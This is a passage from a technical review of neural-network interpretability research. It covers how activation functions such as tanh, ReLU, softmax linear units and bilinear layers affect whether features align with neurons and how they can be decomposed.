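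In the networks with 18 neurons, about 200,000 points met the selection rule after training with ordinary tanh, compared with about 2,000 with the rotation-symmetric version. The difference is large even though one vector can be counted more than once. A vector along one axis lies in 17 of the planes and is counted 17 times, so the 200,000 points could come from only about 12,000 images, roughly a quarter of the training set. The count therefore doesn't establish Bird's conclusion that a great majority of the activations lined up with the observed structure.

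A vector spread evenly over 18 neurons also never appears in the plots, because it has only a third of its length in any one of these planes and the selection rule excludes it. Bird took a nearly empty plot for ordinary tanh as a sign that the activations had gathered along such diagonals. That is possible, but the plot doesn't show it. Even random data can produce faint clusters along the axes, because the planes overlap there, as Bird demonstrated with simulated data. Bird relied on repeated visual comparisons, without a statistical test.

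### Leaky ReLU and the diagonal

Bird repeated the comparison with leaky ReLU, which, unlike tanh, doesn't flatten out for large values. The rotation-symmetric version shrinks vectors shorter than 1 to a hundredth of their length and subtracts 0.99 from the length of the others. Again, only the ordinary version regularly produced narrow beams. But in the compressed layer, most of these beams lay along a single diagonal, where the neurons are all positive or all negative, rather than along the neuron axes.

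Bird's explanation is that leaky ReLU leaves a vector unchanged only when all its entries are positive. With 18 neurons and random signs, this happens once in 262,144 cases. Training may therefore move activations towards the diagonal of this all-positive region, where a small change can determine whether the function rescales them.

The activation function's symmetries alone can't account for that diagonal. If we double one neuron's input weights and halve its output weights, a leaky ReLU network computes the same thing, but the diagonal (1, 1) becomes (2, 1). Only the neuron axes stay in place under all such changes. The neurons' equal scales must therefore come from the starting weights and the training procedure. So an activation function can make the neuron axes special even when the activations being factorized vary mainly along a direction that involves many neurons.

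Bird also built two versions of leaky ReLU that treat positive and negative values symmetrically. Like tanh, these often produced beams along the axes. The new functions resemble leaky ReLU in most other respects, so their beams are good evidence that sign symmetry affects where the clusters form.

### What the comparison leaves open

The two tanh functions differ in how much they compress vectors, as well as in symmetry. If a vector of length 2 is spread evenly over 18 neurons, each entry is about 0.47, where ordinary tanh is nearly linear, so the output still has a length of 1.86. The rotation-symmetric version reduces the length to 0.96. Matching the functions along the axes therefore doesn't match them on typical inputs. A stronger test would also include rotation-symmetric functions that compress typical vectors about as much as ordinary tanh.

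Bird proposes a mechanism based on the gradients, which the optimizer uses to change the weights. Ordinary tanh multiplies each neuron's part of the gradient by the slope at that neuron. When the pre-activations are (2, 0), the part of the gradient at right angles to this vector passes through at full strength. At (1.41, 1.41), a vector of the same length, ordinary tanh reduces the right-angle part to 21 per cent. The rotation-symmetric version reduces it to 48 per cent in both cases. Training with ordinary tanh therefore depends on the vector's angle to the axes, but this calculation doesn't predict whether clusters form on the axes or between them.

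The rotation-symmetric functions often reconstructed images better too. After Bird rescaled the photographs to give each pixel value the same average and spread, rotation-symmetric tanh had lower test error than ordinary tanh at every width and depth. Without rescaling, the results were mixed, and ordinary tanh did best in one network with 32 neurons. Rotation-symmetric leaky ReLU did much better than the ordinary version in every case tested.

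Bird tentatively suggests that clustering discards information needed for reconstruction. The experiments don't separate this from other effects of changing the function. Both tanh functions are nearly linear for small values, so either network could come close to PCA's error by using small encoder weights and large decoder weights. A difference in error may therefore partly reflect how well training worked. Comparing each network's error with PCA's would help to show whether it does.

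If a layer has no special axes, a researcher can choose convenient ones after training. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (Bird, 2026) does this with the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a rotation, a scaling of each axis and another rotation. If the activation functions on both sides are rotation-symmetric, the neighbouring layers can absorb the rotations. Each neuron then connects to only one neuron in the next layer, and the network still computes the same function. For interpretability, Bird suggests choosing axes by independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions. Any features found this way would depend on the data and the method, not on the neuron axes.

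### Labels in tanh layers, inputs in ReLU layers

Even if features don't line up with neurons, the activation function can affect which features a layer keeps. In *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) trained networks with one hidden layer to sort four clusters of random points into two classes. Clusters 1 and 2 formed one class, and clusters 3 and 4 formed the other. A network could solve the task by representing only the class, but it could also keep the differences between clusters in the same class.

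To compare two representations, they computed the dot products between all pairs of points in each, after subtracting the average. With these dot products in matrices K₁ and K₂, the alignment of the representations is

C = Tr(K₁K₂) / √(Tr(K₁K₁) · Tr(K₂K₂))

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Target alignment compares the hidden layer with the labels, and input alignment compares it with the inputs.

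They also used two measures of whether the layer represents the label the same way for different clusters. The parallelism score is the cosine similarity between the step from cluster 3 to cluster 1 and the step from cluster 4 to cluster 2, averaged over such pairings. For cross-condition generalization, they trained a linear classifier on clusters 1 and 3 and tested it on clusters 2 and 4, again averaging over pairings.

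The table shows what each measure gives in two extreme cases, assuming equally spaced inputs and no noise.

| Measure | Hidden layer keeps four equally spaced clusters | Hidden layer keeps only the label |
|---|---|---|
| Target alignment | 0.58 | 1 |
| Input alignment | 1 | 0.58 |
| Parallelism score | 0 | 1 |
| Cross-condition generalization | 50% (chance) | 100% |

Both kinds of network learned the trained labels well, but tanh networks moved towards representing only the labels, while ReLU networks kept more of the arrangement of the inputs. Alleman and colleagues also tested how well a classifier could read other groupings of the clusters from the hidden layer, such as 1 and 3 against 2 and 4. The classifier's accuracy on these groupings rose during training for ReLU and fell for tanh, but stayed high for both.

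When no straight boundary could separate the classes, both tanh and ReLU networks kept the arrangement of the inputs. As the classes became more separable, ReLU networks changed gradually, but tanh networks switched to representing mostly the label once the classes were even slightly separable. Adding noise to the training inputs made tanh networks behave more like ReLU networks.

### Why the two functions learn differently

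Alleman and colleagues explain the difference by following one hidden neuron's input weights, w. Each training step changes them in proportion to

Δw = ε₁f′(w · x₁)x₁ + ε₂f′(w · x₂)x₂ + …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the inputs, f′ is the slope of the activation function, and ε combines the network's error on an input with the neuron's output weight. For a neuron that supports the first class, ε is positive for clusters 1 and 2 and negative for clusters 3 and 4.

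Suppose this neuron starts with a pre-activation of 0.5 for cluster 1 and −0.5 for cluster 2. ReLU's slope is 1 for cluster 1 and 0 for cluster 2, so only cluster 1 affects the neuron's weights, and training makes the neuron respond more to that cluster. Other neurons start with the opposite signs, so the layer comes to distinguish the two clusters.

Tanh has a slope of 0.79 at both 0.5 and −0.5, so the neuron learns from both clusters. When its pre-activations reach 1.5 for cluster 1 and 0.5 for cluster 2, the slopes are 0.18 and 0.79. The response to cluster 1 then grows slowly while the response to cluster 2 catches up, so the neuron comes to represent the label the clusters share.

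This explanation depends on tanh flattening out at both ends. To test it, Alleman and colleagues capped ReLU at 1, using min(max(x, 0), 1), and found that these networks behaved almost identically to tanh networks. Shifting ReLU so that it was linear around zero had only a modest effect.

The capped function matters for choosing a factorization because its outputs are never negative, so NMF's sign constraint suits it as well as it suits ReLU. But the capped function produces label-centered representations like those of a tanh layer. Its symmetries don't predict this result either, since it allows neither tanh's sign flips nor ReLU's rescaling. This result doesn't contradict Bird's, because the alignment measure stays the same under rotation and can't detect whether activations lie along neuron axes.

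The choice of activation function may thus change how many features there are to find. In the four-cluster task, a factorization of a ReLU layer's activations can find separate patterns for the clusters. In a tanh layer, the label accounts for more of the variation, so a factorization with few features may miss the weaker differences within each class. These are predictions, since neither Bird nor Alleman and colleagues factorized the activations they studied.

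### Special axes in ordinary networks

Bird's networks had at most 32 neurons in the layers studied, and Bird doesn't claim that the results transfer directly to transformers. Alleman and colleagues have more evidence that their findings extend to larger networks. They saw an effect in the same direction in networks with 5 and 10 hidden layers, a small convolutional network and ResNet-18, although the size of the effect varied.

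Ordinary networks also have sources of special axes that Bird deliberately removed. One is the optimizer, since the commonly used Adam scales each weight's update separately. Suppose the gradients for the weights from one input to two neurons are 3 and 1. Adam's first step changes both weights by the same amount. If we rotate the neuron axes so that the gradients become 3.16 and 0, the first step changes only one weight. This is a different update to the network, so two networks that compute the same function can train differently.

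This qualifies the earlier argument about the residual stream. Its axes are arbitrary in what the network computes, but training can still favor them over other directions. Normalization that rescales each neuron separately can also favor particular axes, as can a classifier's output layer, which usually has one entry per class. Bird avoided these influences by using plain gradient descent with momentum, no normalization layers and a reconstruction task. That makes it easier to attribute the clustering to the activation function, but it doesn't show how large the activation function's effect is compared with the others in an ordinary network.

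Special axes are also not necessarily interpretable. ConvNeXt is normally trained with a variant of Adam, yet Godfrey and colleagues found more concept matches after rotating the axes of its block outputs. If the optimizer favored the original axes, it did not make them easier to understand.

In an autoencoder trained on photographs, Bird found some special directions with a plausible meaning. Activations along one were strongly negative for ships and aeroplanes and positive for frogs, horses and trucks, so Bird interpreted that direction as the absence of sky and water. Another seemed to respond to eyes, perhaps including car headlights. But Bird picked these examples by hand and judged their meaning from ten broad image categories. Some other directions showed no differences between categories. Bird also measured whole activation vectors, not separate features, so a cluster along one axis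 could represent a common combination of features.

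## Softmax linear units, an activation function designed for interpretable neurons

GELU and ReLU make the neuron axes special, yet many neurons in networks that use them are still polysemantic. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues, working at the AI company Anthropic, tried to design an activation function that would line up more features with single neurons. They called it SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

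Here x is the layer's whole vector of pre-activations, and the multiplication is entry by entry. Written out for neuron i in a layer of n neurons, the activation is

x_i · exp(x_i) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + … + exp(x_n))

SoLU replaces the sigmoid in GELU's approximation, x · sigmoid(1.7x), with softmax, which extends the sigmoid from two options to many. Because the softmax weights add up to 1, one neuron can gain weight only if others lose it.

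### How the neurons compete

Elhage and colleagues illustrate SoLU with the first three vectors in the table. The fourth vector has the same length as (4, 0, 0, 0), which makes the comparison fairer.

| Pre-activations | SoLU activations | Length before | Length after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) | 5.83 | 2.69 |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 3.79 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 2 | 0.5 |
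| (2, 2, 2, 2) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 4 | 1 |

In the first row, the two neurons at 4 reduce the outputs of the two at 1 to almost zero. The second and fourth rows show why this might lead a network to represent features on single neurons. SoLU keeps nearly all of a pattern that lies on one neuron, but only a quarter of a pattern with the same norm spread over four. A network can therefore pass on a stronger signal by giving the feature its own neuron.

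SoLU also grows faster than linearly, which discourages features from sharing a neuron. Without the softmax denominator, a pre-activation of x gives x · exp(x), which is 2.7 at x = 1 and 14.8 at x = 2. If two features each add 1 to the same neuron's pre-activation, its output is more than five times as large when both are present as when only one is. But this only weakly discourages sharing between rare, independent features, because they seldom occur together, as Nanda (2023) notes in *200 COP in MI: Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*.

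Competition between neurons is much stronger in a real layer than in these examples. If a layer has 3,072 neurons and all but one have a pre-activation of 0, the remaining neuron needs a pre-activation of about 8 to keep half its value.

### Performance with and without LayerNorm

In preliminary experiments, SoLU on its own made neurons seem much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. The performance loss was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues then added an extra LayerNorm directly after SoLU. LayerNorm is a standard step that subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and divides the result by their standard deviation.

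With this addition, the loss in performance disappeared. Elhage and colleagues trained pairs of SoLU and ordinary models with 1 to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters. Each SoLU model predicted text as well as an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size. Results on tests of other abilities were similar overall, although SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Training slowed by less than 1 per cent. The SoLU models used the ordinary models' training settings, so tuning these for SoLU might have improved its results.

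Performance fell when the activation function discouraged superposition and recovered when, as Elhage and colleagues came to believe, LayerNorm allowed it again. They consider this the first real, though circumstantial, evidence for superposition. But LayerNorm may have helped partly by restoring the activations to a usable scale, which was the original reason for adding it. In a wide layer where no neuron dominates, every softmax weight is tiny, so the layer's activations nearly vanish.

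### Rating 660 neurons

To compare the models' interpretability, some of the authors looked at randomly chosen neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, they saw about 20 text snippets, with the tokens shaded by how strongly they activated the neuron. They had one to two minutes to find a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, that explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest activations.

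They rated 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the ordinary model at each of five sizes. They also rated 60 neurons from a 16-layer control model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU, for a total of 660.

| Model | Ordinary | SoLU with LayerNorm | LayerNorm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 16, 24 and 40 layers | about 35% interpretable | about 60% | about halfway between, tested at 16 layers |
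| 64 layers | 33% | 42% | not tested |

The gain of about 25 percentage points in models with up to 40 layers is unlikely to be chance, since it is based on 480 neurons and appeared at every size in that range. The 64-layer result is much less certain, because the percentages correspond to about 20 and 25 neurons out of 60, a difference that chance could easily produce. The sample is also too small to rule out a true gain of 25 points.

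Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognize. If so, one might expect neurons in the ordinary models to become harder to interpret with size too, but the share that were interpretable hardly changed. They also suggest that something about very deep models, or how they train, weakens SoLU's effect.

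The control suggests that LayerNorm alone provides part of the benefit. But with only 60 neurons, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, roughly half the gap between the other two results.

One of the three raters found a larger effect than the others. This rater judged about 20 per cent of ordinary neurons interpretable, compared with about 40 per cent for the other two, while all three judged about 60 per cent of SoLU neurons interpretable. It emerged after the ratings that this rater had been less willing to ignore weak activations.

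The raters also saw only text that activated the neuron, plus its surrounding context. A neuron that seems to respond to music might not activate on most phrases about music, and the raters would rarely be able to tell this from the snippets.

### Neurons that became easier to read

In a one-layer model, researchers can check their interpretation of a neuron without relying on example texts, by calculating from the weights which next tokens the neuron promotes. They can do this because, apart from the effects of LayerNorm, each neuron changes the scores of possible next tokens linearly. Elhage and colleagues found a neuron that responds to base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits. Its weights promote random-looking strings of mixed upper and lower case and suppress common English words, as one would expect if the interpretation is right.

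In the larger models, neurons in early layers often put words back together from tokens or separated different uses of the same token. Three neurons responded to "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively, but not in English. Some middle-layer neurons were more abstract, including one that responded to numbers only when they were counts of people. Some late-layer neurons helped write words one token at a time, such as one that responded to "st" and promoted "rag", as in "stragglers".

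The change was most noticeable in the early layers, where Elhage and colleagues had made almost no progress with ordinary models. They did not compare these examples systematically with neurons from ordinary models, so the ratings are the main evidence for the size of the effect.

### How LayerNorm restores what SoLU suppresses

Leaving out its learned settings and a small stabilizing constant, LayerNorm computes

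LN(z) = (z − average of z) / (standard deviation of z)

If we multiply every entry of z by the same positive number, the average and the standard deviation grow by the same factor, so LN(z) doesn't change. The softmax denominator is just such a number, because all neurons share it on a given input. It therefore cancels:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(x_n))) = LN(x · exp(x))

A network that applies x · exp(x) to each neuron separately, followed by LayerNorm, computes exactly the same outputs as one that uses softmax linear units followed by LayerNorm. A large activation in one neuron still shrinks the others, but only because LayerNorm divides them all by a shared standard deviation.

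The next table shows what this does to patterns of different strengths.

| Pre-activations | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 4, 0, 0) | (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.37, 0.37, 0) | (−1, 1, 1, −1) |
| (6, 1, 1, 0) | (5.91, 0.01, 0.01, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |

After SoLU, the pattern in the first row is more than five times as strong as that in the second, but LayerNorm makes them identical. A weak feature spread over several neurons can therefore have its full effect on later layers, even though it looks negligible where the researchers inspect the neurons.

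The last two rows contain the same weak pattern on the second and third neurons. When nothing else is active, LayerNorm restores the pattern. When the first neuron is strongly active, the pattern almost disappears and LayerNorm does not restore it. Elhage and colleagues propose that SoLU models have two tiers of features like these. Features on single neurons dominate whenever they are present, and features spread over many neurons have a large effect only when single-neuron features are absent. They describe the spread-out features as smuggled through SoLU.

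LayerNorm adds a small stabilizing constant to the variance before taking the square root, which limits how far it can restore a weak pattern. A common choice is 0.00001. If 3,072 neurons have normally distributed pre-activations with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the variance of their SoLU activations is about 0.0000013, and LayerNorm would restore them to about a third of the size they would reach without the constant. A trained network's pre-activations may be very different, but LayerNorm still wouldn't cancel the shrinkage exactly.

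The derivation also complicates the ratings, because Elhage and colleagues rated neurons by their SoLU activations before LayerNorm cancels the softmax denominator. Suppose a neuron has a pre-activation of 4 on one input, where three other neurons are at 0, and 5 on a second input, where one of the others is at 7 and two are at 0. SoLU gives 3.79 and 0.60, so the first input ranks higher. In the equivalent network with x · exp(x), the values are 218 and 742, so the second ranks higher. Raters could therefore see different examples for the same neuron in two networks with identical outputs, and score it differently.

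### The "left" and "right" neuron

Elhage and colleagues looked for smuggled features by collecting texts that activated neurons at many levels, before and after LayerNorm. For neurons that seemed interpretable, many more of the texts collected after LayerNorm didn't fit the interpretation, especially at weak activations.

One of them then examined a single neuron more carefully. It appeared to respond to the words "left" and "right", particularly when they described parts of the body. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. Unrelated examples were much more common among weak activations after LayerNorm than before it.

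This is consistent with smuggling, but the check was informal. It covered one neuron, and the person sorting the examples knew whether each came from before or after LayerNorm. Elhage and colleagues believe the effect is real because it was so large. The check also covered only which texts activate the neuron. A direct test of smuggling would remove the weak, unrelated activations after LayerNorm and measure how much worse the model's predictions become.

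### Doubts about the strongest examples

Elhage and colleagues later added a warning to their paper that they had become more pessimistic about the rating method. The examples that activate a neuron most strongly show whether it is monosemantic when strongly active. The researchers had hoped that these examples would also indicate whether the neuron was monosemantic in general, but further experiments made them doubt this, at least for models designed to make strong activations monosemantic.

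SoLU suppresses weak and spread-out patterns, so it could raise its interpretability score by moving unrelated features into the weak activations that raters didn't see. The ratings therefore support only the claim that SoLU makes more neurons interpretable when they are strongly active.

Bricken and colleagues scored the whole range of activity partly for this reason. They also give a more fundamental reason to doubt that an activation function can make every neuron monosemantic. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic.

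Their explanation uses a network with a single neuron that is either on or off. Four features, A, B, C and D, are equally common and never occur together, and each determines a different next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct token.

| When the neuron is on | Prediction when on | Prediction when off | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
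| A only | A, with certainty | B, C or D, equally likely | ¾ · ln 3 ≈ 0.82 |
| A or B | A or B, equally likely | C or D, equally likely | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

The second arrangement has the lower loss, so training favors the polysemantic neuron. If we instead measure the squared error of the predicted probabilities, both arrangements have a loss of 0.5 and the advantage disappears. Toy autoencoders use squared error, so they can underestimate how strongly a language model's training favors polysemantic neurons.

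In the example's second arrangement, A and B produce the same activation, so no factorization of that activation can separate them. Features in superposition have different directions, which a decomposition may be able to find.

Bricken and colleagues concluded that architectural changes could not make language models fully monosemantic, and turned to sparse autoencoders. SoLU may still have a benefit, because their argument is about making every neuron monosemantic, and SoLU only needs to increase the share of neurons that are useful to read.

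### Tests on small language models

Nanda, who co-wrote the SoLU paper, trained matched pairs of small open models with one to four layers. One model in each pair used SoLU and the other used GELU, and both started from the same weights and saw the training data in the same order. In a list of open problems, Nanda invited others to repeat the original ratings on these models, find a better measure and look for smuggling.

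Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, took up the last of these at a hackathon. "Smearing" is another name for spreading a feature over many neurons so that LayerNorm can restore it. They studied the one-layer SoLU model in three ways:

- They measured how much LayerNorm scaled up the activations on different inputs. The factor grew with length for ordinary sentences and for repetitions of the word "ice". For random words it was highest at about 15 tokens and fell steadily beyond 25.
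- They removed values after LayerNorm that had been weak before it, and looked for any with a surprisingly large effect on the loss. They found no distinct group.
- They looked for tokens on which the layer as a whole had a strong effect but no single neuron did. LayerNorm didn't appear to amplify the activations more at such positions than at random ones.

They reported no compelling evidence for smearing and left the question unresolved. They also warned that they had worked quickly and that the paper might contain errors.

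The null result is weak evidence against smearing. If the network spreads a feature over a hundred neurons, each may contribute only about a hundredth of the effect, so removing values one at a time could easily miss it. Removing all of a token's weak activations together would be a better test. The measure of amplification compared average activations before and after LayerNorm. But LayerNorm sets the average over neurons to zero before applying its learned scale and bias, so if the measure averaged over neurons, the ratio doesn't measure amplification.

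Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, compared representations in the three- and four-layer pairs of SoLU and GELU models. They joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another with a trained linear map between their residual streams, and measured how well the combination predicted text. At every layer tested, feeding a SoLU model's representation into a GELU model gave a higher loss than the reverse. They conjectured that SoLU reduces how much useful information the hidden layers can hold.

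This would fit the idea that SoLU suppresses features, and it would be a drawback that ordinary performance tests don't detect. However, the later layers differed too. When Brown and colleagues joined each model to itself, the SoLU models also had lower losses than the GELU models. GELU models may therefore be harder to join to anything, which could account for some of the asymmetry. Comparing each mixed model with the self-joined model that has the same later layers could separate the two effects.

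Other researchers have used SoLU models to test interpretability methods. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) used a six-layer SoLU model with 3,072 neurons per layer to test an automatic method for describing neurons, partly because the model's neurons should be easier to interpret. Results on such a model may overstate how well the method would work on an ordinary transformer.

### SoLU in small vision models

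Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, used SoLU to compare how much networks depend on superposition. They reasoned that if SoLU discourages superposition, the networks that lose the most accuracy when it is added must depend on superposition the most.

They compared three designs for the blocks of a small image classifier. Each block adds its output to a running vector, much as a transformer layer does. They inserted SoLU and a LayerNorm just before that addition and also changed the normalization inside the blocks. Batch normalization rescales each neuron using its values across a batch of images, whereas LayerNorm uses the values of all neurons on one input.

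| Block design | Normalization inside the block | Accuracy lost with SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted bottleneck, as in MobileNetV2 and V3 | batch | nearly 50% |
| Inverted bottleneck | LayerNorm | 17% |
| Sandglass, as in MobileNeXt | batch | 42% |
| Sandglass | LayerNorm | 4% |
| ConvNeXt, changed to use ReLU | batch | 6% |
| ConvNeXt | LayerNorm | about 1% |

The effect of SoLU clearly depends on the rest of the network, but there is less reason to think that accuracy loss measures reliance on superposition. Hollard and colleagues also compared the patterns that different neurons produced across an image. In the original MobileNetV3, most of these patterns were fairly distinct, yet the network lost about half its accuracy when trained with SoLU. The patterns also became more alike, which is not what one would expect from a function that separates features. A simpler explanation may be that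 SoLU made some of these networks hard to train. Hollard and colleagues didn't test whether SoLU made any neurons easier to interpret.

### How SoLU stood in 2026

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues call SoLU an "earlier attempt" at making a network interpretable by changing its architecture. They name smuggling through LayerNorm as its main limitation, which is the usual view, though the direct evidence for smuggling is still thin. The derivation proves that LayerNorm can restore suppressed features, and the "left" and "right" neuron suggests that it does, but hackathon participants found no clear sign of it.

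None of the follow-ups described here repeated the blinded ratings, either with the original method or with examples from the whole range of activity. Nanda later noted on the list of open problems that sparse autoencoders had substantially changed which problems mattered.

Barez and colleagues argue that training may still favor superposition when only one layer is constrained, and they present weight-sparse training as a response because it constrains the whole network. During training, this method keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the others to zero, until in some models less than 1 per cent remain. Each neuron then receives input from few others, and researchers can trace a behavior through a much smaller part of the network. Unlike SoLU with LayerNorm, the method lowers performance, although less so in larger models. It also needs much more computing power than ordinary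 training, and keeping the networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remains difficult.

### Decomposing a SoLU layer

In a SoLU layer, a researcher can read many strong features directly from single neurons. Recovering the features that SoLU suppresses requires a factorization, which is best applied after LayerNorm.

LayerNorm doesn't create these features. Suppose the activations before it factorize exactly as A = ZY. LayerNorm subtracts each input's average, which is a linear operation C, and divides by each input's standard deviation. If the diagonal matrix D holds one over each standard deviation, the result is

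CAD = (CZ)(YD)

The entries of D are positive, so YD has the same signs and zeros as Y, and each feature is present on the same inputs as before. LayerNorm's learned parameters only rescale each neuron and add a constant vector, which a researcher can subtract.

Real factorizations are approximate, however, and the choice matters for them because squared error gives large activations most of the weight. Before LayerNorm, the pattern (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0) has about 29 times the squared length of (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), so a factorization could ignore the weaker pattern with little added error. After LayerNorm, the two patterns have equal length and equal influence on the next layer.

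Taking the data after LayerNorm rules out NMF. Before LayerNorm applies its learned scale and bias, the entries of each vector sum to zero, so some must be negative unless all are zero. Semi-NMF and sparse autoencoders can still handle such data. Alternatively, one could skip the mean subtraction, which the next layer's weights can absorb, and divide x · exp(x) by the standard deviation alone. Since x · exp(x) never falls below about −0.37, the data would usually be close to non-negative, and NMF would need only a small correction.

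SoLU creates one difficulty for all these methods, which assume that each feature has a fixed direction. With ReLU, that assumption holds for a feature that occurs alone and has no added constant. For example, pre-activations of (2, 1) and (4, 2) both give activations in the ratio 2 to 1. With SoLU, the ratio is 5.4 to 1 for the first and 14.8 to 1 for the second. As the feature gets stronger, its direction turns towards its main neuron, and LayerNorm doesn't undo this. A factorization may therefore need several directions for one feature, which would make it look like several features.

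A researcher could use Nanda's matched pairs to measure how much this matters. They could fit the same kind of sparse autoencoder to the SoLU and GELU models, using the SoLU activations after LayerNorm, and compare how many features each dictionary needs. The studies of SoLU described here did not factorize its activations.

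## Bilinear layers and sparsely gated linear neurons

SoLU changed the activation function to make single neurons easier to interpret. Two later designs remove the activation function applied to each neuron so that researchers can decompose the weights instead of the activations. The weights are the same for every input, whereas a factorization of activations misses anything that doesn't occur in the inputs used to collect them.

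Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed bilinear layers for this purpose. A bilinear layer is a gated layer without an activation function on the gate:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

Neuron a has two input directions, w_a and v_a, one row from each of the two matrices. Its activation on an input x is the product (w_a · x)(v_a · x). As in other gated layers, an output matrix then maps the activations to the residual stream.

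### Interactions between pairs of features

Suppose the input is a sum of features, x = y₁z₁ + y₂z₂ + y₃z₃. Multiplying out the product gives the neuron's activation as a sum with one term for each pair of features:

y_i y_j (w · z_i)(v · z_j)

In a bilinear layer, we can calculate the effect of each pair of features from the weights, and that effect doesn't depend on which other features are present. A ReLU neuron's output generally can't be broken down into pairwise effects. For example, ReLU(y₁ + y₂ + y₃ − 2) is 1 when all three features have strength 1 and 0 when any of them is missing, so no pair has an effect on its own.

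Sharkey hoped this would help with networks that represent too many features to list. Researchers might instead learn how a layer builds its features from fewer, simpler ones. The note contains no experiments.

Removing ReLU doesn't rule out superposition. If a neuron's weight vectors w and v point in the same direction, the neuron squares its input along that direction, so a feature whose direction overlaps with theirs by 0.1 produces an activation of only 0.01. Squaring suppresses small overlaps, much as cubing does in a toy autoencoder.

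### From weights to signed squares

The numbers w_ai v_aj form a three-way table, or third-order tensor, with one index for the neuron and two for the input. To get something simpler, a researcher chooses an output direction u, such as the direction that raises the score of the digit 5. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Find how much each neuron contributes to u. If p_a is neuron a's output vector, its contribution is c_a = u · p_a per unit of activation.
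2. Add the neurons' weights into one matrix, B = c₁w₁v₁ᵀ + c₂w₂v₂ᵀ + … The layer's output along u is now xᵀBx.
3. Replace B with the symmetric matrix Q = (B + Bᵀ)/2. This doesn't change the output, because xᵀBx and xᵀBᵀx are the same number.
4. Compute the eigenvectors of Q, which are perpendicular directions e₁, e₂ and so on of length 1, and their eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on.

The output along u is then exactly

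λ₁(e₁ · x)² + λ₂(e₂ · x)² + …

The simplest example is a single neuron that computes x₁x₂, with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Its symmetric matrix has zeros on the diagonal and ½ in the other two places. The eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 with eigenvalue ½ and (1, −1)/√2 with eigenvalue −½, so

x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4

| Input | (x₁ + x₂)²/4 | (x₁ − x₂)²/4 | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 6.25 | 0.25 | 6 |
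| (2, −3) | 0.25 | 6.25 | −6 |
| (−2, 3) | 0.25 | 6.25 | −6 |
| (−2, −3) | 6.25 | 0.25 | 6 |

A single neuron's non-zero eigenvalues are (w · v + |w||v|)/2 and (w · v − |w||v|)/2. One is positive and the other negative, unless w and v lie along the same line. An output direction usually combines many neurons, so it can have many eigenvalues of either sign.

The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary because (−e · x)² equals (e · x)², so an eigenvector doesn't distinguish the two ends of its direction. The sign of its eigenvalue determines whether the term raises or lowers the output. The layer as a whole also produces the same output for x and −x. If a network represents warm and cold as opposite ends of one direction, a bilinear layer can respond to them differently only by combining that direction with something else, such as an added constant.

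Adding constants to a bilinear layer turns (w · x)(v · x) into (w · x + b)(v · x + c), which adds terms linear in x. The same decomposition still works if we append a 1 to every input vector and treat the constants as weights on it. Without the constants, the layer can fit a linear relationship only with quadratic terms. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) describes the reverse problem for ReLU networks, arguing that they extrapolate badly because they become linear outside the range of their training data.

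### What the eigenvectors can miss

Rearranging or rescaling the neurons without changing the layer's function leaves Q the same, which is an advantage over factorizing neuron activations. But the eigenvectors depend on lengths and angles in the input space. For example, x₁x₂ also equals ((2x₁ + x₂)² − (2x₁ − x₂)²)/8, and an equivalent network that stores x₁ at double the size would give these two directions instead.

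The eigenvectors also have to be perpendicular, while features in superposition overlap. Suppose the output along u is (a · x)² + (b · x)², where a and b have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.6. The eigenvectors point along a + b and a − b, with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4, so neither eigenvector matches a feature. If a and b were perpendicular, both eigenvalues would be 1, and any two perpendicular directions in the plane of a and b could serve as the eigenvectors. PCA has the same ambiguity when two directions have equal variance.

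### Strokes of handwritten digits

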